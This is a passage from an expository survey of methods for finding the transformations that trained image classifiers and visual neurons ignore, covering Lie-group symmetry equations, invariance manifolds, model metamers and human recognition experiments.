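The formula depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so applying the same rotation or reflection to both does not change its value. These rotations and reflections form the group O(5). Moskalev and colleagues trained a *multilayer perceptron*, a network without convolutions in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, to reproduce the formula.

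Five-dimensional space has ten independent rotations, one for each pair of axes. The ten smallest singular values were close to zero, and the corresponding matrices had almost no symmetry bias. The network learned the right symmetries even from small training sets, and larger sets made it more invariant to them. As a control, Moskalev and colleagues analysed an untrained network with O(5) symmetry built in, and the method correctly gave zero variance and zero bias.

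The method recovers only the rotations in O(5), because no sequence of small transformations leads from the identity to a reflection. For the same reason, it could not detect a photograph classifier's invariance to left–right flips.

### Four numbers for an image

For an MNIST image, h would have 784² = 614,656 entries, and many solutions would be meaningless. For example, if a pixel is zero in every image, the 784 entries of h that multiply it drop out of every equation and can take any value.

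Moskalev and colleagues therefore let h move positions in the picture instead of mixing pixel values. A 2 × 2 matrix now sends the position u of a pixel in the direction hu, and the equation for an image becomes

Σₚ (change in F per unit of brightness at pixel p) × (slope of the brightness at p along hu) = 0, where the sum runs over all pixels.

Four unknowns remain, covering rotation, rescaling, stretching and slanting about the centre of the picture. Shifts would add two more, as in *Learning Lie Group Symmetry Transformations with Neural Networks* (Gabel, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which fits six numbers to pairs of original and transformed images. The equation uses the slope of the brightness, but brightness jumps from one pixel to the next, so Moskalev and colleagues blur the images slightly before training and analysis.

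Two perceptrons were trained on randomly rotated MNIST digits, one with two layers and 40,000 parameters and the other with six layers and 160,000. In both, the most invariant direction was close to rotation, though in the smaller network it also included some rescaling and slanting. The singular values did not fall as close to zero as in the O(5) test, so neither network was fully invariant. A seven-layer perceptron trained on rotated CIFAR-10 photographs gave a similar result.

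In these experiments, the expected answer was known and was one of only four independent possibilities. The paper does not include the obvious control, a network trained on upright digits, which should give a much weaker rotation symmetry. The code printed with the paper also differentiates the sum of the ten class scores, so it misses changes that cancel out, such as a rotation that lowers the score for "3" and raises the score for "8" by the same amount. Using a separate equation for each score would detect these changes with little extra work.

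### Larger and deeper networks

Moskalev and colleagues then varied the perceptrons' size from 40,000 to 200,000 parameters, in steps of 20,000, and their depth from one to five hidden layers. Networks with more parameters were more invariant and learned more accurate rotations. Among sufficiently large networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones were more invariant than wider ones, but symmetry bias fluctuated in networks with more than three hidden layers.

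Test accuracy had a correlation of −0.49 with symmetry variance and −0.31 with symmetry bias, so more accurate networks tended to have better symmetries. The relationship is loose, since the two measures separately account for about 24% and 10% of the variation in accuracy, and some networks with different symmetries were equally accurate. Network size could also explain part of the relationship, since adding parameters may improve accuracy and invariance independently.

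When Moskalev and colleagues trained three layers separately before putting them back into a seven-layer perceptron, the intermediate layers had more accurate rotations and greater invariance than after ordinary training. The last two layers were about the same either way.

A symmetry recovered from one set of images may not hold for others. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained perceptrons on digits in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. The perceptrons reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a network with the rotations built in. When the researchers gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the learned invariance deteriorated quickly, even when the blending was slight. So the equations would have to be solved again for each kind of image.

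### Comparison with a trained generator

A generator can in principle represent changes that no 2 × 2 matrix can, such as thickening the strokes of a digit. However, its training may stop at a poor solution, and its designer must choose the family's number of parameters in advance. Linear algebra gives every solution of the chosen form, ranked by how well each holds, and does not depend on a random starting point.

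*Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* (Hu, Li and Lin, 2024) compares the two approaches. Its method, LieSD, extends the equations to equivariance by adding a second unknown matrix for the change in the output, and uses one equation per output for each data point. LieGAN instead trains a generator of transformations against a discriminator until the transformed data resemble the originals. The tasks were predicting the motion of two bodies under gravity and recognising the traces of top quarks in particle collisions, where the answer should be unaffected by seven independent transformations.

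| Task | LieSD (linear algebra) | LieGAN (adversarial training) |
|---|---|---|
| Two bodies, evenly distributed data | 0.027 | 0.0003 |
| Two bodies, unevenly distributed data | 0.072 | 0.935 |
| Top quarks | 0.0015 | 2.49 |

*Average error in the recovered set of symmetries, from Hu and colleagues. Lower is better.*

LieGAN was more accurate on evenly distributed data but failed when the distribution was uneven. Hu and colleagues give the example of face photographs, which are mostly frontal. Turning the faces changes the data's distribution but not who is in the pictures, so a discriminator penalises a transformation that a face classifier should ignore. The 2017 method also relies on matching distributions and may have the same weakness. On the top-quark task, LieSD found seven singular values near zero, whereas Hu and colleagues had to tell LieGAN how many symmetries to find.

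Linear algebra can also return too many solutions, and whether they make sense depends on the form the researcher allows. In another task, the output was a 3 × 3 matrix. When Hu and colleagues treated it as a list of nine numbers, 26 singular values were close to zero and the solutions were meaningless. Treating it as a matrix left five solutions: three rotations, one rescaling and one that changed nothing.

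### Nonlinear extensions

The equations remain linear even when the transformations are nonlinear, because the unknowns are coefficients. In *Symmetry Discovery Beyond Affine Transformations*, Shaw, Magner and Moon (2024) write the direction of movement as a weighted sum of chosen functions, mostly polynomials, and solve for the weights.

For the two-pixel filter, including the constant function 1 alongside x₁ and x₂ recovers the missing invariance, "add t to both pixels", and raises the number of independent solutions from two to three. Including x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ as well raises it to six, because adding any of these six functions to both pixels leaves their difference unchanged. In later work, Shaw and colleagues restrict the search to motions that preserve distances, which leaves only "add t to both pixels" for this filter.

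Hu, Li and Lin (2025), in *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data*, apply the same idea to differential equations. They train a network to predict how a system changes, choose a list of functions and find the coefficients by singular value decomposition. Using the recovered symmetries to create extra training data improved the long-range accuracy of networks that solve such equations by more than 20%. *LieDiscover* (2026) builds the list of functions adaptively and takes its derivatives from a fitted formula instead of a network, because a network that predicts well can still have inaccurate derivatives. This inaccuracy is a problem when studying the physical system but not when studying a fixed network, because the network's own derivatives determine its invariances.

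*Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (Karjol, Laxmi and AP, 2026) drops the fixed list and solves for the null directions separately at each point, as the methods for tracing level sets do. The main difficulty is estimating derivatives from scattered samples, which does not arise when one has the network itself. The paper tests the method only on synthetic problems.

Work on newer architectures has mostly used other methods. *LieAugmenter* (2025) learns transformations while training a network rather than extracting them from a fixed one. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points, using randomly transformed copies of the shapes. The transformers learned invariance to shifts, rotations and rescalings from few copies, but needed many more for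 transformations that change angles. The paper also traces a mechanism for rotation invariance. A transformer's attention scores, which control how much each point influences the others, can depend on rotation-invariant products between points. In a trained network, the attention patterns hardly changed when the shape was rotated.

They chose the transformations in advance, though LieGG's equations would suit their networks well, since a linear map of three-dimensional space has only nine unknowns. No extension published by late 2026 appears to have applied the equations to a trained convolutional image classifier or a vision transformer. This is mathematically possible, because the equations require only the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels.

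## Parametrising the images a single unit treats alike

Neuroscientists work on a smaller version of the extraction problem, looking for changes to an image that leave one nerve cell's response the same. Their methods also apply to a single *unit* of an artificial network, meaning one activation at one position. The transformations need not be linear. The search usually starts from the images that excite the unit most rather than from a given photograph.

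### A batch of exciting images

The classic example comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing in mammals. A *simple cell* there responds to a patch of light and dark stripes with a particular orientation, width and *phase* (the position of the stripes within the patch). A *complex cell* responds to such stripes at any phase.

The standard model of a complex cell uses two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If their responses to an image are a and b, the cell's response is a² + b². Stripes at phase z give a = cos z and b = sin z, so the response is cos² z + sin² z = 1 at every phase.

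Researchers often study a unit by searching for the one image that excites it most, but this can miss an invariance. If a complex cell responds slightly more at one phase than at the others, the search tends to return that phase every time, and the cell looks like a simple cell.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, therefore optimised a whole batch of images x₁ to xₙ together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, had a similar idea but used a different loss. Cadena and colleagues' search raises

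Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here yᵢ is the unit's activation for image xᵢ, and P(xᵢ) is the probability an image prior assigns to that image. The distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer is d, and "min" selects the closest pair in the batch. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

They used the smallest distance because a large average does not guarantee that the images cover the whole range. For four images on a circle of radius 1, the six squared distances add up to 16 whether two images sit at one point and two at the opposite point, or all four are evenly spaced. The smallest squared distance is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so only the minimum is larger for the even spread.

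Cadena and colleagues applied the search to early layers of VGG-19, a photograph classifier. In a layer with 256 channels, they could at least double the smallest distance for every unit, and increase it a hundredfold for some, while losing no more than 10% of the activation. Units with random weights in the same architecture allowed much less variety, so most of this invariance came from training.

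Some units responded to a texture regardless of its phase. One responded to a dark grid whatever the position and orientation of its lines. Other units responded to a shape at a fixed position but tolerated small deformations. In the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, Cadena and colleagues found almost no phase-invariant units, although the two networks classify photographs about equally well.

### Why a batch is not yet a family

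A batch of images shows that a unit tolerates variety, but does not provide a way to move from one image to the next. For example, the search might return two images of stripes half a cycle apart, so that one is light wherever the other is dark. Their average is flat grey, which a complex cell does not respond to.

In terms of the two filters, the images are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their midpoint (0, 0) gives a response of zero. The circle (cos z, sin z) is the path that preserves the response, and z is the parameter that the batch lacks. Blending does work for some units, but one cannot assume it will work for a new one. When Cadena and colleagues averaged pairs of images and restored their contrast, many of the shape units still responded strongly.

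### A generator that takes pixel positions

*Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri et al., 2022) trains a generator to produce the whole path. The generator is a *compositional pattern-producing network*, which takes the position (x, y) of a pixel and returns its brightness. Running it for every position produces one image. Baroni and colleagues add a latent code z to the input, so each value of z gives a different image I(z), and the image changes smoothly with z.

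Their generator network has eight hidden layers of 15 units. It receives each position as a set of sines and cosines, which gives control over how fine the patterns can be. The method rescales each image to a fixed average brightness and contrast before it reaches the unit under study, so the generator cannot raise the unit's activation just by increasing contrast.

Training raises the sum of two terms, averaged over a grid of codes. The first is

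L_act = (activation for I(zᵢ)) / (activation for the best image),

where an ordinary search over pixels has already found the best image. This term is about 1 when I(zᵢ) excites the unit as much as possible.

The second is a *contrastive* term, which makes images similar for nearby codes and different for distant ones:

L_contrastive = c · log (A_near / A_far)

A_near = average of exp(s(I(zᵢ), I(zⱼ))/τ) over codes zⱼ near zᵢ

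A_far = average of exp(s(I(zᵢ), I(zₖ))/τ) over all other codes zₖ on the grid

The similarity s is the cosine similarity of the pixels, which is −1 for exact opposites. "Near" means within a tenth of the code's range in either direction. The coefficient c controls the weight of the term, and the *temperature* τ sets how much the most similar pairs dominate the averages. The InfoGAN term in the 2017 method is another way to force variety.

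For a complex cell, the two terms do not conflict. If the generator returns the same image for every code, all similarities are 1 and the logarithm is zero. If varying z instead shifts the stripes through one full cycle of phases, the similarity of two images is the cosine of their phase difference. With τ = 1, the logarithm is then about 0.99, and L_act is still 1. Training therefore favours the full set of phases.

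### Lines, circles and tori

The designer must choose what shape the codes form. Codes of one number can form a line with two ends or a circle, where the largest value is next to the smallest. Baroni and colleagues make a circle by giving the generator cos z and sin z instead of z. Codes of two numbers form a flat sheet if neither number is circular, and a *torus*, the surface of a ring, if both are.

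With a circle, the method almost perfectly recovered the image families of an artificial complex cell and of a unit that responded to a pattern in any orientation, but with a line it recovered only part of each. The two ends of a line count as distant, so the loss requires their images to differ, but a full cycle of phases would end on the same image it started with. For the complex cell, the generator covered only half a cycle, so the images at the two ends were opposites.

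Baroni and colleagues also tried sheets and tori on four artificial units.

| Unit responds to | Shape of the true family | Result with a sheet | Result with a torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern only | Point | One image | One image |
| Any phase | Circle | Part of the phase range, one number unused | All phases, one number unused |
| Any phase and any orientation | Torus | Half of each range | Both in full, one per number |
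| Any phase, orientations within 90° | Cylinder | All the orientations, half the phases | Orientations covered twice, or a sudden jump |

*Families that Baroni and colleagues' generators learned with two-number codes.*

The effect of a wrong choice is clearest in the last case, where a circular code represents a range of orientations with two ends. Because the code returns to its starting point, the generator either runs through the range and back or jumps from one end to the other.

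A code with too few numbers also describes the invariances incompletely. With a single circular number and a unit invariant to both phase and orientation, the generator found a path through the true family, but the path depended on the random starting weights and on τ. With two numbers on a torus, the generator learned both invariances at τ = 0.3 but only phase at τ = 10. A high temperature makes the loss depend mainly on average similarity, so identical images at a few distant codes add little to the loss.

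The first row of the table is an important control, because a method that always returned a varied family would be of little use. A simple cell has only one best image once brightness and contrast are fixed. Moving an image away from it by a small angle δ in pixel space lowers L_act by about δ²/2. Spreading the images around the best one also raises the contrastive term, but on a torus, with c at its final training value, this gain is only about δ²/4, so a single image scores higher than a varied set. With a much larger c, the generator would vary the images in ways the unit does not tolerate.

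The collapse is an advantage over Roman and colleagues' flows. It leaves an unnecessary number in the code without effect, whereas training pushes the flows to move even where no invariant direction is left.

### Families for monkey neurons

Training the generator requires derivatives and responses to many thousands of images, which experimenters cannot get from a living cell. Baroni and colleagues therefore fitted a convolutional network to recordings from 458 V1 neurons in two macaques viewing photographs, and treated each of the network's outputs as the unit under study. For the neurons they present, which they had selected as complex cells, the generator produced striped patches at varying phases, which confirmed a known invariance but did not reveal a new one.

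*Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) compared such families across neurons. Two neurons may have the same invariance but respond to different parts of the image, or to patterns of different size or orientation. Since the generator takes pixel positions as input, an affine transformation of these positions can move, rotate or stretch the entire family without retraining the generator.

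The procedure learns a family of images for neuron A, freezes the generator, and searches for the affine transformation that makes the family excite neuron B most. B's average response measures how well the family fits, on a scale where a grey image scores 0 and B's own best image scores 1. The score depends on which neuron the family was learned for, because a simple cell's one pattern can fully excite a complex cell, but a complex cell's family includes phases to which the simple cell does not respond.

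Repeating this for every pair gives a table of responses, and a standard clustering algorithm groups neurons with similar rows. This recovered the six types in a set of 36 simulated neurons, six of each type. Bashiri and colleagues also applied it to the 100 macaque neurons that the fitted network predicted best and found five groups. The two largest were simple and complex cells. Neurons in one of the smaller groups responded to checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes to them.

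The number of groups depends partly on judgement, because Bashiri and colleagues chose the cut-off after looking at the images. Across five training runs, the groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.75, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The researchers also trained a second network with a different architecture on the same neurons. Families from the first network excited the matching outputs of the second 89% as strongly as the second network's own families did. This makes it less likely that the families are specific to one fitted network, but both networks learned from the same recordings, so errors in the recordings could affect both. Bashiri and colleagues say that only new experiments on live animals could confirm the groups.

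### A check on living neurons

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) made such a check in mice, using images from a search like that of Cadena and colleagues. On the first day, they showed a mouse 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of V1 neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict the responses and used the networks to synthesise images. The next day, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

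For each neuron, they synthesised 20 images that were as different from each other as possible, while each was still predicted to evoke at least 85% of the response to the best image. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the actual response to these images averaged 75% of the response to the best image. The networks had therefore overestimated the invariance somewhat, but most of it held in the actual neurons.

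The 20 images may have produced a response of 75% only because they were close to the best image. To test this, Ding and colleagues altered the best image in random directions, by less than the distance to any of the 20 images. These altered images produced 55% of the response that the 20 images did, and natural image patches that were equally close produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerated the changes in the 20 images better than other changes that were no larger.

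Many of the neurons showed an invariance that Ding and colleagues call *bipartite*. In one part of the image region to which the neuron responds, the pattern has to stay fixed. In the other, the neuron responds to a texture wherever it is cropped. They turned this description into a formula:

x(s) = m_V · T(s) + m_F · x_best

Here x_best is the best image, T(s) is a crop at position s from a larger optimised texture, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts. The two coordinates of s are the parameters, so the family is explicit and has a clear meaning, and its formula contains no neural network. In living neurons, these images evoked 86% of the response to the original 20 images, whereas images made entirely of shifting texture evoked 31%.

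Ding and colleagues also ran Baroni and colleagues' method on their fitted networks and got images similar to those from their own search. This agreement matters because each method biases its results in its own way. The formula is also a simplification, since it divides the region into only two parts and allows only shifts.

In the same recordings, other neurons still carried information that was missing from a single neuron's response, so one neuron's invariance establishes little about the whole system. Ding and colleagues took pairs of images that both strongly excited a given neuron and trained a simple classifier to tell the two images apart using the V1 population's responses. Median accuracy was 80%, against 50% by chance.

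### Units of ordinary classifiers

Baroni and colleagues' losses need only a unit's activation and its derivatives, so they could apply unchanged to a unit in a trained classifier. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, which searches without derivatives for images that a unit treats alike, notes that families of images found with a network fitted to a neuron are only as good as the network's match to that neuron. A classifier removes this source of error because the network itself is the object of study.

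As of late 2026, no published work appears to train a pattern-producing network on the units of an ordinary photograph classifier. The public code, from sinzlab, is meant for models of biological neurons. Researchers studying classifiers have mostly searched for separate images, as Cadena and colleagues did.

*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on what a generator would have to handle. Wang and Ponce studied a ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading alterations to its input. For 60 units in each of six layers, they used an image generator with a code of 4,096 numbers to search for images that gave the unit a chosen activation. Some searches started from an image that strongly excited the unit, and others from random codes.

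At the same activation, the searches from random codes found images farther from the strongly exciting image than the searches starting at that image could reach. In one middle layer, they were about 1.5 times as far away, and the ratio was larger in later layers. Assuming that a search can reach every part of a connected piece, Wang and Ponce conclude that the level sets generally consist of separate pieces. A smooth generator with a connected code cannot cover several pieces without passing through images that give a different activation, so covering one unit's level set might take several generators, started from different images.

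Their results also show that a family of images can all produce a high response without revealing an interesting invariance. Any isolated peak in a unit's response is surrounded by a closed loop of images that all give, say, 90% of the maximum. In the layer just before the class scores, the farthest images at a given activation were on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest ones. The response there falls at a similar rate in most directions, so a loop around the peak reveals little about what the unit specifically ignores. Middle layers had much larger ratios, with some directions in which the response hardly fell. Ding and colleagues' controls at matched distances would help to distinguish the two cases in a classifier.

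Naming the transformations would still be difficult. Wang and Ponce found one neuron in a monkey's visual cortex for which a loop of equal responses took an object through the colours of the rainbow, but most loops had no simple description. The bipartite formula may help with some units, since Ding and colleagues point out that artificial networks also contain units that respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. Fitting the formula to those units would require only a fixed mask and a texture search like that of Cadena and colleagues.

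Two changes would bring the method closer to extracting a classifier's invariances. The first is to start from a photograph. The present losses find images that excite a unit as much as possible. They could instead penalise any difference from the activation the photograph produces, and require one value of z to reproduce the photograph. The second is to preserve all the class scores instead of one unit's activation. For deep units, the generator would probably also need an image prior.

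## Whether people also ignore what the network ignores

The methods so far look for changes to an image that leave a network's output the same, but people may not ignore the same changes. Someone reading a digit ignores thicker strokes, but not a change that turns a 3 into an 8. Researchers have therefore shown people images that a network responds to in the same way and asked what they see.

### Recognising a network's metamers

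Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for ten networks that recognise objects in photographs. As in feature inversion, they started from random noise and matched a photograph's activations at a chosen layer, but without an image prior. They counted a metamer as successful only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than those of random pairs of photographs match each other, and the network gave it the photograph's label.

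People saw photographs and metamers and sorted each into one of 16 categories, so guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. Feather and colleagues did not ask whether a metamer looked identical to its photograph, because people can notice many differences that don't matter for naming an object.

Metamers from early layers often closely resembled the photographs. People recognised metamers from deeper layers less often and were close to guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on pictures with altered textures.

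Metamers look noisy partly because gradient descent starts from noise. Suppose the layer is the two-pixel filter (1, −1), the photograph is (5, 3) and the noise is (70, 20). Gradient descent lowers the first pixel and raises the second by equal amounts until they differ by 2, which gives (46, 44). The filter ignores the sum of the pixels, so the sum stays at 90, its value in the noise, while the photograph's sum is 8. Metamers therefore prove that a level set contains images that people would reject, but they don't show what share of the set those images make up.

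*Adversarial training* made metamers easier to recognise. An algorithm searches for a small change to each training image that makes the network mislabel it, and the network then learns to label the altered image correctly. Training with random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit. People still recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than photographs. Among 25 such networks, resistance to adversarial changes correlated only weakly with how recognisable the metamers were (0.31, not statistically significant).

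The metamers that people failed to recognise were mostly unrecognisable to other networks too. Josh McDermott, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the networks seem to have "idiosyncratic invariances", meaning that each has some of its own. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) therefore matches one image to several networks, switching between them every few steps. With groups of convolutional networks, this could produce natural-looking, recognisable images even from late layers. The method removes changes that only some of the networks ignore, so it reveals the invariances they share but misses many of those specific to any one network.

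### The search affects the verdict

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, also matched noise to photographs, then asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original noise. People chose the photograph 5% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 99.5% for an adversarially trained one. This is a lenient test, since an image can look more like a cat than like noise without looking much like a cat. In a harder test, people matched each image to one of three similar photographs, and they were still right 97% of the time for the adversarially trained network.

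Nanda and colleagues then tried many versions of the search, and to compare them replaced human judgements with LPIPS, a computed measure of visual similarity that had ranked the networks much as people did. For an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, none of the images found without an image prior were closer to the photograph than to the noise. Adding a prior that favours natural-looking images raised the share to 21%. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the prior raised it from 63% to 79%.

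A third search was for images that matched the photograph's activations but looked as different from it as possible. The share fell to about 1% or less for both networks. However, this search used LPIPS both to find and to judge the images, and no people rated the results, so the drop may partly reflect weaknesses in LPIPS.

Feather and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a smoothness penalty to the search for AlexNet's metamers. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, though less so than adversarial training did. A high recognition rate may therefore come from the prior as well as from the network, so networks can be compared fairly only by using the same search for each.

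### When the meaning changes and the output does not

A classifier would rarely encounter noise-like metamers. It fails more seriously when an image clearly changes to show something different but the output stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this *excessive invariance* in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with an invertible classifier, which turns an image into as many numbers as the image has pixel values. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores. The rest, called nuisance variables, play no part in the classification. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the nuisance variables of another, then ran the network backwards to obtain an image.

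The same trick works for the two-pixel filter if one records the sum of the pixels as well as their difference. The image (5, 3) has a difference of 2, and the image (20, 30) has a sum of 50. The only image with that difference and that sum is (26, 24), which gives the same response as the first image but has the overall brightness of the second.

Each ImageNet result looked like the photograph that had supplied its nuisance variables, but the network gave it the same 1,000 class probabilities as the other photograph. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5% against 28.7%. A gradient search found the same failure in ResNet-152, which is not invertible, although the class scores matched only approximately.

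Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards class scores for predicting the label but not for using all the relevant evidence. For example, if colour alone identified every orange in the training data, the network could achieve a low loss without using shape. They add a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and train the network to make that classifier fail. This moves information about the label into the class scores.

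People have judged such changes on MNIST, the dataset Kilcher and colleagues used in their experiment. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered digits so that people would read them differently. For each test digit, their algorithm found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied over some of the pixels that differed. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits.

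For 55 of the 100 digits altered in this way, at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label. The successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. When people switched to a new label, an ordinary classifier gave the same label 80% of the time. Five classifiers designed to resist adversarial changes did so only 27% to 58% of the time, so they were more likely to ignore a change that mattered to people.

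One defended classifier has a proven test-set accuracy of at least 87%, even if every pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of them. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label, even when the change has turned the digit into another one.

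Adversarial training can make a layer's metamers more recognisable, as Feather and colleagues found, and still make the predicted label too stable. Feather and colleagues matched all the activations at a layer, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked only at the label after changes of limited size. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, even training against quite small changes made the label less responsive to changes that people noticed. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

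Tramèr and colleagues' procedure would also suit the digits that an extraction method produces. People all gave the same label to 98 out of 100 untouched digits, so disagreement about a transformed digit would probably be due to the transformation.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Metamers keep a whole layer's activations the same, and no term in the basic search moves the image away from the photograph. The method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, called Stretch-and-Squeeze, preserves only one unit's response and deliberately looks for images that are as different as possible. It starts from a reference image x* and searches for an image x with two aims:

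- raise ‖a(x) − a(x*)‖, the distance between the two images at a chosen layer (the "stretch")
- lower |u(x) − u(x*)|, the change in the response u of a later unit (the "squeeze")

The stretch can also use the pixels directly. An image generator, pretrained on natural images, produces each candidate x from a code of 4,096 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm tries 50 codes per round, ranks their images, and uses the best 30% to guide the next round of sampling. It needs only the responses, not their derivatives. A run of 500 rounds takes about two minutes on one graphics card.

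The ranking does not require a weight for each aim. Suppose image A is at a distance of 200 and changes the response by 20%, B is at 250 and changes it by 30%, and C is at 190 and changes it by 25%. C ranks below A because A is farther away and changes the response less. Neither A nor B is better on both measures, so they share a rank, and the algorithm puts A first because its response is closer to the reference's.

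The main test used 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, each for one ImageNet category. Each unit's reference was the image that an earlier search had found to excite it most. Over ten runs per unit, the response fell by an average of 34%. The pixel distance from the reference averaged 271, while two photographs of the same category are typically about 143 apart. Since each image has 224 × 224 × 3 colour values between 0 and 1, a distance of 271 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.7 per value.

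Rotating, shifting and rescaling the reference image moved it less far in pixel space than Stretch-and-Squeeze did, yet the most extreme of these changes reduced the response considerably more. The output units therefore tolerate some large changes better than these standard transformations. But when the researchers instead searched for small changes with a large effect, a distance of only 72 reduced the response by 111%, to below zero.

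It was necessary both to maximise pixel distance and to preserve the unit's response. Maximising distance alone gave images that hardly excited the unit. When only the response was preserved, the images were no farther from the reference than the random starting images.

The kind of change depended on where the search measured distance. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, and stretching a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour. Stretching a late layer tended to change the object's pose or show several copies of it. These descriptions are approximate, since stretching the pixels, for example, also changed the object's size. But a simple classifier could identify the stretched layer from the pixels with over 80% accuracy for the adversarially trained network and almost perfect accuracy for an ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

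### What people recognised

For the recognition test, the researchers used photographs from 12 categories as references and made new images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Twenty-five people saw each image for a twentieth of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and chose one of the 12 categories.

People recognised the adversarially trained network's images better overall, but the two networks showed opposite trends. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best when the search had stretched the pixels and worst when it had stretched the late layer. For the ordinary network, stretching the late layer gave the most recognisable images. (In the paper's statistics, the comparison of this network's late and middle layers has the opposite sign, probably by mistake.)

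The images that most strongly activated the adversarially trained network's units were about as recognisable as photographs. The network and people disagreed about the other images that the units responded to, but someone who looked only at the most activating images would conclude that the two agreed almost perfectly.

The researchers also gave the images to other networks. The kinds of image that the adversarially trained networks recognised easily closely matched those that people recognised easily.

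| Source of the images | Method | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Metamers | 99% | 88% | 12% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 22% | 26% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Metamers | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 94% | 86% | 89% |

*Average accuracy of six adversarially trained observer networks, from* *Stretching Beyond the Obvious**. Guessing gives 8%.*

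For the ordinary network, recognition of metamers falls with depth while recognition of the Stretch-and-Squeeze images rises. These results are compatible because the layer has a different role in each method. A metamer has to match the photograph at the chosen layer, and a late layer leaves more freedom to change the image. Stretch-and-Squeeze always preserves the same output unit's response, and the layer determines only which differences the search rewards.

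Two vision transformers, one of them trained to match images with text, showed a third pattern. Stretching the pixels produced images that were hard to recognise, while the middle and late layers gave more recognisable images that resembled each other. Only observer networks judged these images, so it is unknown whether people would agree.

### Tolerance and the generator's influence

A 34% drop in response shows tolerance rather than strict invariance, which would leave the output unchanged. But the reference image is a demanding standard, because the search made it to excite the unit as much as possible. Most of the altered images still excited their unit more than 99.9% of photographs did. The stopping rule may also add to the drop, because a run ends once 90% of the current images excite the unit at least as much as the best of about 1.2 million photographs, even if the reference excites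 it more.

The search also keeps only one of the 1,000 class scores near its original value, so another class's score could rise above it and change the predicted label.

The second caution is that the image generator learned from natural images, so it tends to produce natural-looking results whatever the network responds to. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the Stretch-and-Squeeze images lacked the fine, noise-like patterns that usually appear in images optimised for such networks, and the researchers attribute this to the generator. They chose an older generator because newer ones, such as diffusion models, would impose even more realistic detail.

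Searching with a generator probably makes the network's invariances look more acceptable to people than they are, as Nanda and colleagues' results suggest. The comparison between the two ResNets is safer because both used the same generator. The absolute recognition rates are weaker evidence about the networks, since a search without the generator might find many images that nobody would recognise.

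Like Cadena and colleagues' search, Stretch-and-Squeeze returns separate images rather than a parametrised family like those a pattern-producing network learns. Its samples suggest how many parameters a family might need. The researchers collected 500 images for each layer from the unit for chickadees, a kind of small bird. A method that allows for curved families estimated that the images varied in 10 to 30 independent ways, depending on the layer. A method that assumes flat families needed between 230 and 340 directions to account for 95% of the variation. The gap suggests that the families are strongly curved.

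### Changes that people miss

The studies so far test whether people notice a change that a network ignores. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, instead take changes that a network registers and measure how large they must be before people notice them.

Kamao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to define directions in which to alter a photograph. They derived the directions from statistics of how strongly pairs of filters respond together at an early, a middle and a late layer. Eight people saw the original and the altered image in random order, then saw one of them again and said which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and a mistake made it larger. The computer generated new images during the experiment until it found the size of change each person could detect about 71% of the time.

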